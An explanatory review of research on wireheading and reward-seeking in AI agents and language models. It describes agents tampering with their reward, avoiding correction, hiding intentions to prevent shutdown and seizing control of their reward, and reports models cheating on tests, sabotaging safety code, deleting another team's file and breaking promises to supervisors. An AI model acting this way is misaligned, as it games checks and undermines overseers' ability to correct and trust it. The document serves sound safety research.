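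*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that the argument requires a box that cannot produce truly random observations and an agent that cannot already predict its environment. The first condition matters because random noise is always surprising. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a curiosity-driven agent a television full of noise and the ability to change the channel. The television drastically slowed the agent's learning.

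Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general-purpose AI. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proves that, for certain ways of weighting the future, such an agent eventually explores its world optimally without a teacher. Hibbard objected that this agent's utility function is too specialised, and wanted a remedy for agents with many kinds of goals. A knowledge-seeking household robot, for example, would study the resident closely but have no reason to make her comfortable.

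Ring and Orseau also considered an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets the highest reward for as long as its code stays intact. In a simplified case where its code can only be replaced by a program that always gets a reward of 0, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole goal is to preserve its code. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a conflict, because they have to replace their observations with false ones, which prevents them from seeing danger coming.

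### Judging plans by present goals

The main proposed remedy changes how an agent evaluates its plans. The household robot could compare plans by the number it expects to find in its memory tomorrow. It could instead apply today's formula to the readings it expects tomorrow, or to the conditions it expects in the house. Suppose that if it tampers with its score, it then leaves the resident alone and her comfort falls to 0.5. The three methods rate the same plans differently:

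| Method of judging plans | Read the newspaper | Falsify the inputs | Change the formula or stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected stored score | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Today's formula, expected readings | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Today's formula, expected conditions | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

A robot that chooses actions by the stored score it expects will change the formula or overwrite the score. A robot that applies its current formula to the sensor readings it expects will leave the formula and the score alone, but it will falsify the readings. Only a robot that applies its current formula to the conditions it expects in the house will read the newspaper.

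Several researchers arrived at parts of this idea. Jürgen Schmidhuber applied it to agents that can rewrite their own code. He would let such an agent change its utility function only after proving that the change is useful by the standard of its current one. Yampolskiy also quotes Stephen Omohundro's example of a chess machine that has to win as many games as possible and keeps count of its wins in memory. If the machine understands what winning a game is, it can predict that raising the count will not win any games, and that a version of itself that spends its time doing so will win fewer.

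To deal with false inputs, Daniel Dewey proposed a utility function that depends on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. That history would include hanging the photograph, so the function could disregard later input from the camera. Hibbard's proposal, described earlier, computes utility from the agent's model of the world.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 formal analysis by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter. They found that self-modification is harmless if an agent judges the future by its current utility function, but dangerous if the agent is "hedonistic", judging each future by the utility function it would have then. An agent that does not foresee the effects of changing its utility function is indifferent to such changes and may make one for no good reason.

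An agent that judges plans by its present goals may also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. A user corrects the mistake if the agent visits them. The agent can also change the reward function itself by visiting certain squares.

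- An agent that maximises observed reward changes the function to reward both, then collects both.
- An agent that uses its current function, and takes into account how changes would affect its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its current function, but plans as if that function will never change, neither avoids the user nor tampers, and collects diamonds.

The last design allows people to correct the agent, but the agent has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage. Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. But if people can inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

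### Where the remedy fails

An agent that judges plans by a model of the world can still raise its score by changing the model. Suppose the robot has heard the resident coughing and calling out, and puts the chance that she is comfortable at 0.3. It could delete its memory of the sounds, and would then put the chance at 0.9. If it values plans by what it will believe tomorrow, deleting the memory looks like an improvement of 0.6. If it values plans by its present model, deleting the memory is still worth only 0.3, because the model predicts that this won't stop her coughing. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to tamper with its model if it plans with the present one and ignores the effects of later changes to it.

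The model can still change by accident. In Everitt and colleagues' example, one model represents 90% confidence in some fact as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). If the robot's first number stood for "comfortable" and retraining swapped the two, the same utility function would give the highest value to situations in which the resident is almost certainly uncomfortable. The robot would then work to make her uncomfortable, even though its beliefs were accurate.

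Everitt and colleagues also require that the utility function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and that the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done its task. If the robot cannot observe any difference between a contented resident and a polite one, its model need not represent that difference. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a short defence of Hibbard's approach, acknowledges that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For instance, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

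Everitt and colleagues discuss another option, in which the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about a goal it cannot change. Such an agent gains nothing by falsifying the evidence, since false evidence would only mislead it. But it has a reason to seek more information, possibly by interrogating people against their will. Its designers also have to specify how people's words and actions relate to what those people want, and if the designers get this wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

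Yampolskiy doubts that any agent could predict the effects of changing itself well enough. If an agent judged such changes correctly 99% of the time and made trillions of decisions a second, it would go astray almost immediately. This calculation treats every decision as one about self-modification and leaves out the agent's option of refusing any change whose effects are unclear. However, refusing would not protect the agent from changes it wrongly believed to be safe. Even 100 decisions about self-modification at 99% accuracy carry a 63% chance of at least one mistake.

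Yampolskiy also surveys simpler defences. He expects that hiding or encrypting the scoring code, as Lenat effectively did, will work for agents less capable than humans, but a superintelligent agent might break the protection or get a third party to do so. If designers reset the reward function at regular intervals, an agent could change it again after each reset. Competition might favour agents that do not wirehead, but not if a single agent became so powerful that it had no competitors. He concludes that wireheading remains unsolved for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability, although many experts he cites believed that such agents would choose not to do it.

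### The argument that advanced agents would interfere

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward, with catastrophic consequences for people. Cohen, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind this argument:

1. The agent can form hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works at least as well as a person can.
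2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It does not have a strong initial bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal that delivers its reward.
4. It can cheaply test that hypothesis against the one its designers intended.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
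6. It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

In one version of the household robot example, a visiting nurse enters the robot's score on a tablet every evening. The robot could explain its scores by the resident's wellbeing or by the number on the tablet, and both explanations fit an ordinary evening equally well. Under the first four assumptions, the robot thinks of both and looks for an experiment with little downside. It might raise the figure on the tablet one evening when the resident is no better than usual. If its score goes up, only the number on the tablet explains the result, and the robot has learned that it can get high scores by controlling the tablet.

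The fifth assumption implies that the robot can probably find a way to keep control. The main threat is then that somebody will take the tablet away. If the robot expects a score of 1 on each of the next 10,000 days, even a 1% chance of losing all of it would lower its expected total by 100 points. As long as any risk remains, the robot has a reason to reduce it further, using whatever resources would help. The sixth assumption implies that people would lose the resulting conflict.

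*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that such an agent would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to stop people from shutting it down. The prospect of tampering later would therefore give it a reason to deceive people and protect itself from the start. If this is right, a long period of good behaviour would be weak evidence that an agent was safe.

Cohen accepts that the assumptions do not hold for every agent. An agent that had only ever seen chessboards, for example, would probably favour the explanation that reward comes from winning at chess. For an agent that plans only a short way ahead, an experiment may take up too much of the time it cares about. In a deliberately optimistic estimate, he gave a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people not trying to avoid the problem would violate at least one assumption. This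 figure is his personal judgement and does not follow from the argument.

### Whether the goal refers to the score

The third assumption is unnecessary for a robot told to maximise its own satisfaction score, because its goal already refers to the score. It is also unnecessary for CogPrime, whose ubergoals refer to the agent's own readings. The dispute is mainly about agents whose goals come from training.

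Critics of the argument point out that in many training methods, reward is a signal that adjusts the agent's program so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. The agent doesn't have to want the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts litter in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of the robot's program that recognise litter, pick it up and carry it to the bin. The robot may later discover that the button produces reward. If its motives are about litter, it has no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since the reward would train it to press the button instead of picking up litter. Such a robot would judge plans by its present goals even though nobody designed it to do so.

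Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily make reward the agent's goal, just as evolution selected for reproduction without making it animals' one goal. If reward and clean floors always went together in training, the agent could have learned to pursue either.

Cohen replies that an agent must deliberately seek reward to get a lot of it in many different settings. He imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward and then do that. His opponents answer that people approach a new game with ideas of what counts as success and revise them as they play. Cohen considers this the same process, because reward is the measure of success in this case.

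His example shows that a capable agent must use reward as evidence. It is less clear that the agent would still prefer reward if reward no longer matched success. A person can learn the rules of a game by watching the score without wanting to edit the score. In a 2026 presentation, de Font Reaulx formalises this distinction. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the agent both learns from reward and aims for it. In his alternative, a hidden quantity determines what is valuable, and reward is only an observation that helps the agent estimate it. Other evidence can also change the estimate, as when somebody wants a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories. But the agent still has to start with some view of what the hidden quantity might be. If it considers the reward signal itself a serious possibility, Cohen's third assumption applies again.

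Whether an agent pursues reward may also depend on how it is trained. A question on a discussion forum, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer gwern's claim that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle when they do. An agent that searches possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward is plainly pursuing reward, but one that has only learned habits from past rewards may not be. Large language models complicate the critics' case because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any tendency to think about reward that they picked up from that text.

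Both sides use human behaviour as evidence. Most people do not devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward systems, and many would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a perfectly happy illusion. In three accounts of this behaviour, the people who resist want something other than the reward signal. The first is that they care about their children, friends and work, which the machine would not improve and might harm. Somebody who cared only about feeling happy would not have this reason to refuse. Cohen argues that people are not pure reinforcement learners, since many of their desires are innate. Yampolskiy thinks that some people do wirehead because they have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily. He considers people with a goal they would not give up for anything the least likely to wirehead.

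Some agents would avoid wireheading for less reassuring reasons. A simple agent may not know how to tamper with its score, and beliefs are hard to change at will. A person running from a predator cannot decide to believe she is on a beach. These obstacles matter less for an artificial agent that understands its own code and can edit it.

### Best policies and trained agents

Most of these arguments predict what an agent would do if it pursued its goal perfectly. Training can also produce wireheading in systems too weak to plan it. Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, Llama gave its summaries of news articles nearly full marks, while their quality stayed around 0.05 out of 1. Models trained on an outside score reached about 0.20. Training strengthens whatever outputs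 precede reward, so this could happen without the model having high grades as a goal. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three quarters of the answers right.

Metoyer found a case in which wireheading harmed an agent's performance even though the best policy would have completed the task. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. They also had three artificial needs and got a reward for reducing them. An extra action set all three needs to zero but did nothing towards the goal. Because agents lost as much reward when a need grew as they regained by relieving it, no agent could gain more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. On all 200 layouts Metoyer checked, at least one route to the goal earned more than that. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy used the extra action once or twice and still reached the goal.

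The trained agents did much worse. With the extra action available, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most of the agents that failed were still acting almost at random at the end of training. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with no satisfaction signal, and 1 of 20 with a signal that the agent could reset. When 0.1 points were deducted for each use of the extra action, the agents learned the task in every run.

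## Experiments with systems trained to maximise a score

The closest experiments to an agent with one self-measured goal train language models using a score they compute from their own answers. Developers usually train a model on mathematics by having a program compare its final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 if they match. In these experiments, the reward is based on the model's confidence or on how well several of its answers agree, without a correct answer for comparison.

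Such a score can rise because the model works out what would raise it and acts on that, or because training has strengthened habits that happened to raise it, in a model that never considers the score. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls the first case reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. A model can do either without the other. For example, a model that considers faking a software test result, but does the work properly because it expects the grader to notice, is seeking reward but not hacking.

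### Rewards for confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on a measure called self-certainty. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and first assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty is the KL divergence between equal probabilities for all tokens and the probabilities the model actually assigns, averaged over the response. With V tokens in the vocabulary and natural logarithms, each step contributes

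−(1/V) × (log(V × p₁) + log(V × p₂) + … )

with one term for the probability of each token. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0, 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 would give 1.61. The result is the same whether the favoured token is right or wrong.

The models had 1.5 or 3 billion parameters and trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. A model wrote seven solutions to each problem, and training made the more self-certain ones more likely. For comparison, other copies went through the same training with rewards for correct answers. The larger model got these results:

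| Test | Before training | Trained on confidence | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH500) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Training on confidence produced most of the gain in mathematics that training on correct answers did, and a larger gain in programming, which neither copy had been trained on. The smaller model's score on school mathematics rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. But it had at first answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of this gain probably came from learning to answer coherently.

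In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of computing the score. When a fixed copy of the original model computed it, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to inflate the score by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the model in training computed its own score, so that the scorer changed along with it, training stayed stable.

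Adding the problem is reward hacking, but the experiment gives no evidence that the model was seeking a high score. Some responses could have included an extra problem by chance and scored well, and training could then have made such responses more common.

Training collapsed in other versions of the method, when the researchers rewarded low entropy (another measure of confidence) or gave rewards at random. It also collapsed when they adjusted the model directly to increase self-certainty, instead of using self-certainty to choose which responses to reinforce.

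### Rewards for agreement

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B when its answers to the same problem matched. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it. If the right answer was 15, but 14 solutions gave 12 and only 10 gave 15, the 14 wrong solutions earned the reward.

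The researchers used three sets of training problems and tested the model on three other sets of competition problems. With each training set, the model's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy. With two of the sets, it did about as well as a model trained on correct answers. With the third and hardest, DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply.

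As accuracy collapsed, the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. If all 32 solutions give the same answer, they all match the majority, so each earns the full reward. Training on another of the training sets led to the same collapse after more than two passes.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that this kind of reward makes the majority answer more and more likely, whether or not it is right. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. If each round of training continued until it could gain nothing more, the probability would become

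new p = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Here k is greater than 1, and it is larger when the penalty for changing the model is weaker. If k is 2 and the majority answer starts at 40%, it reaches 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91% in four rounds. Real training goes only part of the way in each round, but p still approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

He and colleagues assume in their proof that the majority answer to each question never changes. If that were true, accuracy on the training questions would level off at the share whose first majority answer was right, and would have no reason to fall afterwards. The theorem therefore explains why gains stop better than why accuracy collapses. Accuracy on the training questions can collapse only if the majority answers get worse, as they did when Shafayat and colleagues' model began giving the same answer to nearly every question.

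The number of questions seems to matter. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on a competition with only 30 questions, accuracy rose a little and stayed there. They suggest that the model soon settled on an answer to each question, so all its solutions agreed and training had nothing left to change. With a large collection, the model keeps meeting questions on which its solutions disagree, and it seems to be easier for the model to remove that disagreement by giving a stock answer than by learning to solve the questions.

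### How long the gains last

He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute for itself, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Performance rose and then fell with all five. Changing the training settings usually affected only when the fall began. With the most stable combination of settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

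The rewards failed in different ways. One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model learned to write very short answers because adding tokens lowers this product. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 20-token response 0.12. Two rewards based on average entropy led the model to repeat itself, because a phrase it has already written is easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

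To see what the model was learning, He and colleagues also trained it on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases, its main answer stayed right or wrong as before, and the model became more confident in it. Two wrong answers became right, and one right answer became wrong. In six cases where the most highly rewarded solutions to the training problem were usually wrong, the model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. He and colleagues think that becoming more confident helps wherever the model already favours the right answer.

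According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is not settled when training without correct answers works. The paper cites evidence that gains can also come from meaningless rewards or from test questions the model has already seen. An early improvement in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the self-computed score measured accuracy well.

Zhao and colleagues' stable result does not hold generally either. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that long training on self-computed rewards failed for every model tested except one specialised in mathematics. Even that model stayed stable only with majority voting, and it collapsed after about 200 updates with self-certainty. Letting the scorer change along with the model may therefore have only delayed the problem in Zhao and colleagues' run.

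Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. This delayed the collapse, and the model reached about the same accuracy as one trained with correct answers on the full set.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once, before training, and never updated them. Training became much more stable and accuracy was about as high.

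The success of the last remedy seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can exploit a fixed scorer. This is probably because the fixed scorer scored any text the model produced, so the model could raise its score by writing something new. A fixed list of answers may contain errors, but the model cannot change the list by giving a different answer more often.

The damage from a collapse also varies. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority voting did about as well on programming and general knowledge after their mathematics performance collapsed as they had before. They had learned to give a wrong but consistent final answer, while their reasoning stayed mostly orderly. Rewards for confidence or low entropy affected other tasks differently because they concentrated the model's probabilities on a small set of tokens. Majority voting can also disrupt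 the reasoning, as it did in Shafayat and colleagues' model, which produced nearly random text after its collapse.

These experiments are good evidence that a self-computed score can keep rising while performance collapses, but not that the models were seeking the score. A model can learn a stock answer without knowing about the vote, because training rewards the answer whenever it wins. The household robot in the earlier examples, however, predicts its satisfaction score before choosing an action, so it could find the equivalent of a stock answer by planning, without first happening upon it during training.

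### Curiosity and the noisy television

In an older case, an agent is rewarded for curiosity. It predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of its error. This encourages it to explore, because a familiar place becomes predictable and stops being rewarding. For example, a new corridor might earn a reward of 0.8 on the first visit, then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent soon has a reason to go somewhere else.

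A television showing random images never becomes predictable, so if the agent's score for watching it also starts at 0.8, the score is still 0.8 on the hundredth visit. This is why the noisy television in the experiment Metoyer describes slowed the agent's learning so much.

The agent measured surprise accurately. The mistake was to treat surprise as a sign that the agent was learning, so this is specification gaming and not wireheading. It is also an example of a score shaping an agent's habits. The agent only had to learn that certain actions near the television brought reward, which it could do without any notion of curiosity or of how its reward was calculated.

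### Gaming a score set by others

Most evidence of specification gaming comes from systems whose scores somebody else sets. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers expected an agent seeking points to finish the race as well. Instead, the agent circled in a place where the targets kept reappearing. It crashed, caught fire and did not finish the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. Meinke uses this as an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking, because the agent had no concept of reward.

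Language models can have such a concept, and can also recognise what a user wants. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought o3 might have cheated more on the first set because it could read the scoring code. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating methods was what the user had intended, it consistently answered no. The cheating was therefore not a simple misunderstanding of the task, but o3 may still have cheated out of habit, even though it could recognise cheating when asked.

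A later case looks more like deliberate pursuit of a score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model used intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same way. Information about a test is useful mainly to a system that will use it to pass, although training could also have taught the model to gather such information as a routine.

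In a November 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats could work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unlike those tasks. For example, when the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

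The training had never rewarded sabotage, so pursuit of a high score does not readily explain it. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model continued to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned something about what sort of behaviour was expected of it. Højmark and colleagues describe changing the instructions as a partial remedy, since models trained in this way can still generalise badly.

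### Cheating rates in late 2026

Cheating remains common, but the rate varies widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. Its cheating test covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same company also differ. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

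*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists several kinds of behaviour that the test counts as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion met the literal request but had little to do with pleasing a grader.

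*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to the security news site CyberScoop, the institute found no relationship between how capable a model was and how readily it cheated. Its researchers thought the methods used to train and align a model mattered more. Models also failed to acknowledge that they were cheating. When a user challenged them, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

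These rates don't measure how many models seek reward. A model that cheats in 60% of runs may have learned bad habits. One that cheats in 1% may be trying to do what users want, or it may hold back because it expects graders to catch it. The difference would matter once nobody was checking, because a model that behaves well only to satisfy a grader would no longer have a reason to.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

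Højmark and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, devised a way to distinguish these cases. A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an invented disagreement. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
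2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used single quotation marks.

If R₁ is the rate in the first copy and R₂ the rate in the second, the result is

log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive number means that the model follows the grader's preference. For example, rates of 80% and 20% give about 2.8. Log odds make it easier to compare tasks where one style is already very common with tasks where it is rare.

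The documents have to describe two conflicting preferences because a model may assume that one authority shares another's views. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, if the documents had mentioned only a grader's preference, a model that cared about its users could have followed that preference because it believed users shared it.

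The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right authority in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and the training probably didn't overcome this.

The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Choices changed much less over training when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership. This suggests that training made beliefs about the grader in particular more important.

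A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents describe | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader wants the task completed, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task completed | 24% | 9% |

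The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A general decline in honesty cannot explain this, because the late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though this went against the stated wishes of the company's leadership. The late version's 87% rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents, so it already usually broke the promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

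Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to pass programming tests by altering them. On short programming tasks, this training increased the average shift in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents did not mention the cheats, so the first model at least seems to have learned something more general than a few ways to cheat.

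Changing the models' beliefs about the grader changed what they did, which is much better evidence of reward-seeking than a high cheating rate. The results do not establish why the models followed the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or use it to protect some other goal by avoiding further training. Following the grader's preferences is also not wireheading. It is like the household robot doing whatever the visiting nurse scores highly, rather than taking control of her tablet.

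### Other evidence and a failed replication

In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Checking only the written reasoning therefore misses some of this behaviour. It can also mislead, since a model may discuss a grader and then act for other reasons.

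Researchers at Anthropic have looked at activity inside models. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This indicates that the model was using a representation of the grader to earn reward, rather than acting only from blind habit.

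The main experiment covers only one training run of one series of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers had to revise the documents repeatedly to get reliable results, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could simply mean that the documents had not worked.

This makes a later negative result harder to interpret. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find it. Either this training does not always produce reward-seeking, or the method failed to detect it in Olmo.

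### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Variety in training may help explain why some models seek reward and others do not. If a model trains on 1,000 tasks of the same type, it practises a habit suited to that type on all of them. If the tasks are split evenly among 100 types, it practises each specialised habit on only 10, but it can use all 1,000 to practise working out what the grader rewards.

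*Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model where reasoning about reward starts with a small probability. With enough variety, training makes this reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers tested it in several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework tracks how often a trait appears, so researchers still need a separate test to decide whether the trait is reward-seeking, such as changing a model's beliefs about its grader.

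In the simple mathematical model, varied training makes an agent reason more about reward only if it already does so to some degree. Language models can learn this reasoning from their training text. The boat-racing agent had no such text to learn from, so more varied races would have given it different habits without making it reason about its score.

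## Whether several measures are harder to game than one

One safety argument for giving an agent several top-level goals is that behaviour that falsely raises one measure will probably not raise the others. For example, a household robot could distort the reading from a resident's wristband by warming it, but a camera would still show that she was unhappy. The strength of this argument depends on whether the measures go wrong for the same reasons and on how the designers combine them.

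### Averaging four measures of the same thing

Suppose the robot averages four measures of a plan's true value, V, each with an error like the one in the earlier formula U = V + E. If the errors are independent, high ones partly cancel low ones, and their average has a variance of only 1/4. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

- The averaged score has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118.
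- The highest of 1,000 such scores averages about 3.24 × 1.118 ≈ 3.62.
- V makes up 1/1.25, or 80%, of a high score on average, so the chosen plan has an expected V of 0.8 × 3.62 ≈ 2.90.

The expected V was 2.29 with one measure and would be 3.24 with a perfect measure. Adding three more measures closes nearly two thirds of that gap.

Errors often have a common cause, however. If the resident pretends to be content, then a camera, a microphone and a questionnaire will all overstate her comfort. When any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n errors has a variance of

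(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For four measures and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the average error is 3.4/4 = 0.85. The averaged score then has a variance of 1.85, and the chosen plan has an expected V of 3.24/√1.85 ≈ 2.38, little better than with one measure. Even an unlimited number of measures of the same kind would raise expected V only to about 2.42, because the variance of the average error cannot fall below 0.8. Adding a single measure with an independent error to the original four would raise it to about 2.68, if the robot weighted the measures by their reliability.

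Averaging measures can do harm when errors are rare but very large. In the earlier example, where one plan in a thousand had a faulty score, the best-scoring of 1,000 plans had an expected V of 1.19. If the robot averages four such measures with independent faults, about four times as many plans have a fault somewhere, and one huge error can dominate a plan's average. The chance that all 1,000 plans are fault-free falls from 37% to 2%, and expected V falls to 0.06. If the robot instead used the lowest of the four readings, a plan would need faults in all four to get a false high score, and expected V would be almost 3.24. But if every fault affected all four measures, the lowest reading would be no better than a single measure.

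### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, two groups tested whether several reward models are harder to game than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the random starting values of the part that outputs the score. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, as Gao and colleagues had, and in some runs mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters.

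They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the scores' variance, which penalises disagreement. Suppose one answer scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another scores 1.5 from every model. The first has the higher average, 2 against 1.5. But its scores have a variance of 4, so with a multiple of 0.5 its penalised score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, and the second answer wins. The second also wins on the lowest score, 1.5 against 1.

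When a program chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the true score never declined under either of the cautious rules. It did decline under the plain average if the comparisons contained mislabelled examples. Final true scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with mislabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the language model noticeably worse.

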